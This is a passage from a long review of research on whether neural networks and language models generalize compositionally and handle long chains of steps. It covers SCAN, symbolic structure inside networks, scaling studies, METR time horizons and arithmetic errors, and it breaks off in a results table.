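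The network often mistranslated a phrase equivalent to "red surround blue after blue thrice". The correct answer is three blue discs, followed by red, blue, red. It could translate the same phrase with "blue" in place of "red". A learner that had acquired the rule would treat all colours alike, but the network's accuracy depended on which colour it had seen only on its own in the examples. With the examples in a fixed order, it got 62% right when that colour was green, but only 16% when it was yellow.

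Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rules slightly. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a new word for repeating a disc three times, but not one for repeating it nine times or for leaving it as a single disc. It failed on these rules even when the answer was among the examples and it only had to copy it. New networks trained without any rules that produced four discs could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times.

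In November, Willkomm and colleagues trained their own copy of the network. It scored 95.2% on the standard benchmark, but 178 of the benchmark's 200 languages used a combination of rule types that had occurred in training, and only one had a rule type absent from training.

Accuracy fell steadily as phrases became longer. It was 98.4% for two-word phrases and 64.5% for eight-word phrases, although the training data included phrases of up to eight words. It was 16.3% for nine-word phrases and below 1% for ten-word phrases.

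The most informative experiment used two rules for combining phrases: f, which reversed the order of their meanings, and g, which kept it. The examples showed both rules and both ways of combining them, and the network translated every example correctly. The researchers then posed queries that combined f, g and f. They also tested the network separately on the inner part of each query and on the outer step with the correct inner result filled in. The network answered both parts correctly in 98.8% of cases, but never answered a full query correctly. It usually responded as if all three rules had been f. In the matching test with g, f and g, it answered both parts correctly every time, but the full query only 2.6% of the time.

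Lake and Baroni had said that their method should work only on languages similar to those in training, so the failures with nine repetitions and nine-word phrases were to be expected. The failure to combine f and g is much stronger evidence against their conclusion, because the rules and lengths were all within the training range. But neither study tested people on its new tasks, so neither refutes the claim that the network and people make similar mistakes.

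### What follows for larger models

A language model with 20 billion parameters is about 14,000 times as large as these networks, and it learns from varied text instead of one artificial task. Willkomm and colleagues suggest that larger models may have the same weakness, hidden by the breadth of their training data. That is possible, but the failures of a small network do not establish it. GPT-4's score of 58% does not settle the question either, because the model dates from 2023 and had no special training on the task.

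SCAN and the later studies showed that a high average score on examples like those in training does not establish that a model has learned the rules, and this lesson applies to models of any size. A better test changes one feature at a time and checks whether a model that gets the parts right also gets the whole right. Researchers have begun to measure how performance on held-out combinations changes as models and training data grow.

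### Symbol-like structure inside networks

We can't tell from a network's good behaviour whether it represents a sentence in parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, 2026) looked for such parts directly. It tested whether ordinary networks learn something like Smolensky's role and filler vectors without anyone building them in.

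They chose a set of possible roles, such as positions in a list, and fitted Smolensky's formula to a network's internal vectors. They then replaced the network's vectors with the formula's and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. In small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, the replacement worked at least 99.98% of the time when a role gave a letter's position from both ends of the list. It failed when the formula recorded only which letters were present.

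The researchers also studied seven language models and examined one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, in more detail on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. Replacing its internal representations of the problem with those from the formula lowered its accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points on every task.

A formula could fit these vectors without describing anything the model uses, so they also edited individual parts of them. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then usually behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. This is good evidence against the objection that the parts of Smolensky's sum can't cause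 anything.

In another test, they fitted the formula without some pairs of roles and fillers. The formula still predicted those pairs much better than chance for almost all the networks, but not on the arithmetic task. So the networks do not seem to store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as unrelated items, which undermines the premise that a network's representations are an unstructured list.

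McCoy and colleagues conclude that the symbols inside networks are approximate. They trained a separate program to reconstruct sentences from the vector that a language model produces at the full stop. The program reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS. It reconstructed 96% when they gave it the formula's cleaner versions of the same vectors, even though they had trained it only on the originals. The model seems to use a noisy version of the structure that the formula describes exactly.

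This evidence is limited. The researchers had to propose the roles themselves, used short problems with a fairly fixed form, and have not explained how networks produce this structure. The structure may also depend on training data written by people, whose language is already systematic. If so, training on such data could be part of the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, although it makes systematicity likely but not guaranteed.

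Structured representations also do not ensure that a network can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues give the example of word2vec, an older program that learns one vector for each word. Its vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to its vector for "queen". But word2vec is only a lookup table, so it would have had no suitable vector for "queen" if the word had never appeared in its training text. Similarly, a network could have well-structured representations only for the combinations in its training data. This might be why networks in the COGS experiments could interpret "hedgehog" as a subject but often not as an object. Nobody has yet tested whether this explains the failures of more complex networks.

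## New combinations at scale

The experiments with SCAN and meta-learning used small networks, so some of their failures might disappear with larger networks and more data. A combinatorial argument gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a task has K parts, and each part can be any of M modules, such as the objects in a scene or the operations in a program. The number of possible tasks is then on the order of M^K. With 1,000 modules and five parts, there are about 10^15 tasks, so a dataset with a trillion different tasks would cover 0.1% of them. With six parts, it would cover 0.0001%.

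The count is correct, and no dataset can include every combination. But the conclusion that networks will fail on the missing ones also assumes that a network has to learn each combination separately. Many researchers have drawn a milder conclusion from the count, that engineers should build compositional structure into networks instead of relying on scale.

### Training on a small share of the tasks

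Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether standard networks need this help. Their tasks come from a "hyperteacher", which makes a different function for every combination of modules:

y = Ω ReLU( Σ z_m Θ_m x )

The input x is a list of 16 numbers, and each of the M modules Θ_m is a fixed table of random weights. A task selects up to K modules and gives each a strength z_m between 0.5 and 1. The hyperteacher adds up the selected tables, applies the total to x, replaces negative values with zero (the ReLU step) and mixes the results using a table Ω, shared by all tasks, to produce y. A student network receives x and a description of the task, and learns to output y.

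Redhardt and colleagues held out between 12.5% and 99.9% of the combinations and tested the students on those. In a family of a million tasks, holding out 99.9% still leaves 1,000 for training. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Scores on unseen combinations rose with the number of combinations in training. Larger students also did better if they had enough data, even though a larger network has more room to memorize.

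They then measured how many training tasks a student needed to reach an R² above 0.95. As they increased M with K fixed at 4, 5 or 6, the number needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. This is direct evidence against the premise that networks learn each combination separately. They did not repeat this measurement with a growing K, where the number of combinations rises exponentially, so the evidence is strongest for a growing number of modules.

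A theorem helps to explain the result. For any M, some network with on the order of

1/√ε + M

units comes within ε of the hyperteacher's answer on every combination. The proof constructs such a network. Its first layer computes the weighted sum of the tables, which takes a number of units proportional to M. Later layers multiply this sum by x, using the identity ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4 and approximating each square with short straight lines. Doubling M when K is 6 multiplies M^K by 64, but it at most roughly doubles the size of this network. A network that memorized every task would have to grow with the number of tasks.

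The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds it in practice because networks tend to learn simple functions, and the compact solution is far simpler than a memorized list.

They also looked for the parts of a task inside the trained students. They fitted a linear decoder, which estimates the strengths z_m from weighted sums of a network's hidden activations. For students that generalized well, the decoder's R² on unseen tasks was between 0.90 and 0.99. It worked even when the student had to infer the task from examples of inputs and outputs, although a linear decoder applied directly to the task description then did worse than guessing the average. The decoder did badly on students that generalized badly, even when the input listed the strengths explicitly.

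Four image generators, tested on prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt," also succeeded more often on the kinds of prompt whose parts a linear decoder could recover from the models' activations. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the decodable parts cause the success.

Scale did not help with every gap in the training tasks. Students failed if one module never appeared in training, or if every module appeared but the modules formed two groups that never mixed. In the second case, two different hyperteachers can give the same outputs on all the training tasks and different outputs on tasks that mix the groups, so no learner can determine the right answer from the data. Scores also fell when a few modules appeared only rarely.

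### More images or more combinations?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reported results that look much worse for scaling in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained image classifiers to identify two properties at once, such as a digit and its colour. If each property has n values, there are n² combinations, and each value appears in k of them during training.

With n = 3 and k = 2, the classifiers were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy on unseen ones typically dropped by 27% to 95%. For coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit dropped by about 78%. For some properties, the drop was only 3% to 17%.

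Uselis and colleagues then gave the classifiers up to four times as many images of the same combinations. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. In this test k was 1, so each value appeared in only one combination. Suppose every 0 in the training images is red, every 1 is green and every 2 is blue. A classifier can then name every digit correctly from its colour alone, and more images of the same kind will not reveal the mistake. This is an extreme case of the disconnected training tasks that caused the hyperteacher's students to fail.

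The classifiers did generalize better when Uselis and colleagues increased either the number of values or the number of combinations per value. Once training included more than about 75% of the combinations, accuracy on the rest was above 90% for most of the image collections.

At that point, the networks' internal representations were also close to sums of parts, with one vector for "red" and another for "square". A network with this structure can work out what a red circle looks like from three other combinations:

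red circle = red square − blue square + blue circle

Uselis and colleagues proved that if the representations are exact sums of this kind, two combinations per value can be enough to classify all the others. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that is 200 combinations out of 10,000. But their classifiers developed this structure only after seeing most of the combinations, so the theorem describes a best case. Large models already trained by others on varied images, such as CLIP and DINOv2, had some of this structure and did better than classifiers trained from scratch, but were far from perfect.

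The two studies are consistent because Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations, while Uselis and colleagues' larger datasets contained more pictures of the same three combinations. The results depend on coverage, meaning how many different combinations appear in training and whether they link all the parts together.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, separated coverage from the amount of data by keeping the number of images fixed. They trained diffusion models to draw coloured shapes from a total of 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images. Including more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones, even though each combination then had fewer images. Including more images of each combination gave no consistent gain. They also varied the number of shapes and colours, using about 15,000 images each time:

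| Average number of colours seen with each shape | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 40% |
| 4 | 59% to 100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

If six colours per shape were always enough, the number of combinations needed would grow only in proportion to the number of shapes, and the M^K argument would be much weaker. The tests had at most 8 shapes and 16 colours, so they are only weak evidence that six is always enough.

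When the models had to draw a given number of a given shape, accuracy stayed low even with 75% of the combinations in training, mostly because the objects touched and merged. The models also did poorly on values outside the training range. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles with a radius of up to about 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. This limit is separate from the one in the M^K argument, which concerns new combinations of values seen in training.

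These results are hard to apply to real data because nobody has a complete list of the modules that make up photographs or text. Uselis and colleagues point out that even LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple".

### Combined skills in language models

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text (pretraining), then improve it through post-training. Post-training methods include supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate worked answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts.

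In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) studied whether post-training can teach a model to combine skills. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and a small programming language with 119 operations, many of which change grids of coloured squares. The model was shown three grids, each before and after a change, and had to write a program that made the change. It never succeeded before fine-tuning.

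After fine-tuning on 450 programs with a single operation, the model still solved none of the new tasks that required operations nested two deep. Adding 250 examples of depth two raised its success rate on such tasks to 33.6%. This figure is the share of tasks solved in at least one of 64 attempts (pass@64), so the single-attempt rate is lower.

The added examples had to require both operations. Flipping a grid top to bottom and then left to right doesn't qualify, because it is the same as rotating the grid by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in this language. After training on 100 examples whose programs could be replaced by simpler ones, the model solved at most about 1% of the new tasks. It solved 18.3% after training on 100 examples whose programs could not be simplified and whose grids were chosen to rule out simpler explanations.

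The 119 operations form over 14,000 ordered pairs, although in many of them the operations do not fit together. The model therefore seems to have learned something about combining operations in general from a small sample. The evidence is limited because holding out whole programs does not guarantee that every pair of operations in the test was new. The ability also hardly extended to greater depth. After the model was trained on 250 examples of depth two, its pass@64 at depth three was only 2.2%.

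Reinforcement learning added little in these experiments. It raised pass@64 by about two percentage points, and the gain disappeared when the model had 512 attempts. Other studies found much larger gains. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on separate problems. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on three-step problems and tested them on unseen combinations of two to eight steps. Models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning scored about 40 percentage points higher on average than those trained with fine-tuning alone.

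Ma and Anand suggest that reinforcement learning succeeds when pretraining has given the model some relevant ability. The experiments in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) support this. A model pretrained only on single operations scored 0% on their combination, and reinforcement learning did not help. When pretraining included a modest share of combined examples, reinforcement learning improved the model's score.

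Coverage may matter for individual skills too. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), skills that a language model had learned separately worked together mainly if they had appeared together in training, although one also worked with an addition skill it had never been paired with. By contrast, in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that models did reuse parts in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models solved puzzles with more numbers and with solution structures absent from training, though some structures remained difficult.

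Models also find it easier to recombine known skills than to learn a new one. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The model's success rate on unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, rose from near zero to 60–70%, but it stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports weak transfer to tasks that need a skill the model never practised.

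### Arithmetic questions with irrelevant details

A well-known test of deployed models seemed to show that they fail when familiar questions change slightly. In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which makes new versions of school arithmetic questions by changing the names and numbers. A further test, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that was supposed to make no difference, such as a remark that some of the fruit was unusually small. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and do not really reason.

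A rerun in March 2026 pointed to a different explanation. Apple had not released the questions with added clauses, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones. They then asked GPT-5.5 whether each clause was irrelevant, and it approved only 117. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's shots later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could change the player's total.

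On the full set, the drop in accuracy was close to Apple's original result. On the 117 approved questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. The version of GPT-4o tested was already available in 2024, so its smaller drop must have come from the choice of questions rather than progress in AI.

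The sample of 117 is small, and judging what is irrelevant is partly subjective. A second model approved 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but there was still no detectable drop on the questions it approved. Nobody outside Apple can check whether the original questions were equally ambiguous. Even so, the rerun greatly weakens GSM-NoOp as evidence that models can't handle new combinations of familiar material, because many of the "errors" may have been sensible readings of unclear questions.

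### Reliability on easy questions

Current models still make mistakes that surprise people. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in a family differ only in details such as names or layout.

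The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

Simple arithmetic explains some of this gap. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on every answer would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better because many of their errors were on the same questions each time. Small errors can also add up over a long calculation, but these questions are short.

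Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reveals consistent weaknesses in models.

If the models' main difficulty were combining steps, more time to reason should help, and it does with text and symbols. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its score for getting all 16 answers right rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions. But reasoning can't do much for a model that has misread a picture, and on visual questions the score rose only from 67% to 70%.

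The model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise in only 8% of its wrong answers. For example, it gave the standard solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These errors look like reliance on remembered combinations, so they fit the older criticism better than the other errors do.

The pattern within families is harder to interpret. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. This resembles the behavior of the unsystematic minds that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. But different models often failed on the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models tested got the same question wrong, which suggests that some questions were harder to see or understand than they looked.

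Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures do not measure how often models fail in everyday use. People answered the original question in each family correctly about 91% of the time, but nobody tested how consistently they answered the variants.

The results fit the combinatorial argument poorly. If models had to learn every combination separately, they would fail on most new questions, but the best models answer nearly all of them correctly. The remaining errors come mainly from perception. Poor coverage in the training data may still contribute to these errors, since a cluttered scene is itself a combination of objects, positions and overlaps. Kelly and colleagues could not test this because they did not know which scenes the models they compared had seen in training.

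## Long chains of steps and compounding errors

A model that answers nearly every short question correctly can still fail at long tasks, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. In 2023 LeCun used this to argue against language models in slides for a debate at New York University. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they add one token at a time to what they have already written. LeCun made the forecast from this argument himself, in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

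### LeCun's formula

Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but lists three assumptions behind it:

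- The error rate is the same for every token.
- Errors are independent, so an earlier mistake makes a later one neither more nor less likely.
- Errors are permanent, so an answer that has gone wrong stays wrong.

Under these assumptions, the chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to support a much more optimistic conclusion. Improving step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the feasible length, so that length can grow exponentially even as the gains in step accuracy shrink. How much the formula limits language models therefore depends on how fast e falls, which can only be found by measurement.

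In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei reject the assumption of a constant error rate. They cite evidence that only about 9% of tokens depend much on distant context, and propose that the serious errors occur at these "key tokens". If 9% of tokens had an error rate of 1% and the rest were always right, the half-success length would rise from 69 tokens to about 770. The decay would still be exponential unless the number of key tokens grew more slowly than the text. They expect it to, because even a book draws on a limited number of facts. This is plausible for an essay but doubtful for a long calculation, in which every step may matter.

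### Recovery from mistakes

The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. Miranda suggests testing LeCun's formula against a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a chain that is on track leaves it with probability e, and a chain that is off track returns with probability r. If it starts on track, its probability of being on track after t steps is

r/(r + e) + (e/(r + e))(1 − r − e)^t

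With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the second term almost disappears within 20 steps, and the probability settles at 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, however long the chain gets.

Over 1,000 steps, such a chain goes off track nine or ten times on average and takes about five steps to return each time. Its chance of never making a mistake is still 0.99^1000, as in LeCun's formula, while the 95% is its chance of being right at a given late step. For some tasks only the final state matters. A programmer who introduces ten bugs and fixes them all has a working program. For others, a single mistake, such as an irreversible payment to the wrong account, is enough to cause failure.

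A checker is one source of recovery. Suppose it catches a fraction c of wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and makes the model redo every step it rejects. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is then

e(1 − c)/(1 − ec)

With e = 1% and c = 90%, this is about 0.1%, so the half-success length rises from 69 steps to nearly 690 for about 1% more work. With a perfect checker, such as a program that verifies each line of a formal proof, even a poor model can finish a long task. A model that gets each step right half the time needs about 2,000 attempts to complete 1,000 steps. Without a checker, it would have to attempt the whole chain about 10^301 times. Real tasks are harder because a valid step can still lead to a dead end, and the model then has to backtrack.

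*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that asking a model to reconsider its answers can also spoil correct ones, and that the benefit of self-correction depends on where the feedback comes from. Suppose a request to reconsider gives the two-state chain its recovery rate of 0.2 but also spoils 5% of correct steps. The chain then has about a 0.06 probability of going off track at each step, and is on track only 77% of the time. A failed software test is better feedback because it does not depend on the model's own judgment.

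Earlier research on machines that learn by copying an expert had reached a similar conclusion. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the total loss from such a machine's mistakes can grow as the square of the task's length. One mistake can put the machine in a situation the expert never demonstrated, where it keeps making more. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon showed that the loss grows only in proportion to the length if the machine also practises in the situations its own mistakes create, and if mistakes are quick to repair. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, LeCun likewise argues that language models drift away from familiar text as they write, a version of the argument that does not assume that errors are independent.

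### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. In the main test, it had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant error rate of 1%, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer, but accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on.

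To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, models with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and greater size did not prevent this. They call this effect self-conditioning. It happens possibly because training to predict likely text teaches a model to continue a pattern of mistakes. Since earlier errors made later ones more likely, the errors were not independent either, and this made the models do worse than LeCun's formula would predict from their first-turn accuracy.

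The effect disappeared in models trained to "think", meaning to write out reasoning before they answer. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the record were all right or all wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The record also left out their earlier reasoning, and its absence may have helped them treat each turn as new.

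Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed at most six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would mean about one error per 10,000 steps. The task is artificial, and success at it does not guarantee success at long real tasks, which offer many possible actions at each step.

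### The length of tasks that agents complete

METR tests agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a code editor. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length means the time a human expert needs, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster.

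METR's estimate for GPT-4 comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and its estimates for the two Claude Opus models come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The figures are only roughly comparable because METR has changed its set of tasks over time.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 55 minutes |
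| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The week-long tasks that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 continue this rise. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly seven months since 2019 and about four months since 2023.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time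 changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

These results refute the forecast that long tasks would stay out of reach for autoregressive models. They also test the formula. If an agent failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were close to that ratio, with an 80% horizon of 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of 55 minutes. However, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%, so the ratio is weak evidence for a constant failure rate.

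Repeated attempts at the same task give better evidence of whether agents fail through accumulated random errors. METR runs each agent six times on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused its failures and each attempt had a 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks that the agent cannot do, rather than from accumulated small errors.

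The formula is still a useful warning about reliability. Under a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR does not measure 99% horizons, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Success on METR's tasks also does not guarantee success in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The 26.7-hour figure is Naam's reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier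 tasks.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. This result fits the recovery model, since an agent can repair a mistake only if something reveals it. Another possible explanation is that the models lack good judgment about research.

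### Multiplication and long addition

Arithmetic has been a popular test of long calculations because the method is simple and the answers are easy to check. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 on many multiplication problems, it became nearly perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed at larger ones. They concluded that transformers match pieces of calculations from their training data instead of learning the method. They also proved, under assumptions close to LeCun's, that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially as problems grow.

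Later work suggested that the training method caused the failures. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues trained networks with two to 12 layers to multiply four-digit numbers. With standard training, all scored below 1%. A network scored 100% when its training started with written intermediate steps that were gradually removed. The researchers could read running sums from its internal activations, but not from those of the networks that failed.

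They then returned to the two-layer network and added a second training objective, keeping track of the running sums. Its accuracy rose to 99%. The small network could already represent a good method, but ordinary training had not found it. Intermediate results help with parity in the same way.

Deployed models still made mistakes when they added long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues tested seven Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems on 100 random additions at each length from one to 100 digits. They asked for only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every system except one that could run code.

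Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number a few places to the left or right before adding. In a close carry error, it carries a one when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when the column adds up to 10. These accounted for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three and has to treat any leftover digits differently.

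LeCun's formula described the carry errors fairly well. Bie and colleagues chose additions, typically of about 75 digits, with exactly 15 close carries. They assumed that a model is equally likely to get each close carry wrong, independently of the others, and predicted how many it would get right before its first error. The predictions were often close to the results, though several models did better than predicted on the last close carry. The formula suited this task because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, and a model that writes only the answer cannot correct it.

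*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested 67 models on multiplying seven pairs of numbers, five times each. In a June 2026 update that added newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved that problem in May 2025, but its answer key was slightly wrong at the time, so a correct answer may not have counted. Seven fixed problems are too few to establish an error rate, but the results show that the 2023 failures at multiplying four-digit numbers were not a permanent limit.

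### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Another argument concerns how much a transformer can compute before it produces its next token. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which run one after another, and each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. The number of sequential steps is therefore the same for an input of ten tokens as for one of a million.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this into a theorem in 2023. They considered transformers that store each number with precision that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. They showed that a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute anything such a transformer computes in one pass. The circuit's gates are simple, such as one that outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1.

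Most theorists believe that circuits of this kind cannot solve some problems that are easy to solve one step at a time. One example is finding the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of swaps, each between two cups. A person can do this by carrying out the swaps in order. If this conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it in one pass for lists of every length.

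Writing out intermediate steps lifts this limit. If the model writes down the new arrangement after every swap, each pass only has to apply one swap to the last arrangement written. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. If the number of tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small.

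Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem still holds for each single pass, and they did not offer it as a forecast about AI systems. To predict from it that language models could never follow a long series of changes, one would also have to assume that models answer in one pass. That assumption fairly described how people mostly used GPT-3 in 2020, but it stopped being true when models began to write out their reasoning. The second theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

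The limit on one pass does not explain the failures at arithmetic, because circuits of this kind can multiply two numbers of any length and add up a long list. In Guerzhoy's terms, models failed at multiplication because of a limit on learning, not on representation. The two-layer network with 99% accuracy also suggests this.

### Deep calculations and tools

Written reasoning alone does not make long calculations reliable. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested this with a hidden function made of many terms. Each term depends on its own switch and three of 12 other variables, and equals 1 only if all four are 1. The function outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1. A model receives the first g terms and 32 input-output examples, and must identify the three variables in the next term. To do so, it has to calculate the known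 terms in each example and cancel their effect on the output.

There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right less than 0.5% of the time. Koplow and colleagues ran two frontier models at high reasoning effort, with and without the ability to write and run code. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts.

| Known terms (g) | Sol 5.6 alone | Opus 4.8 alone | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 with code |
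|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
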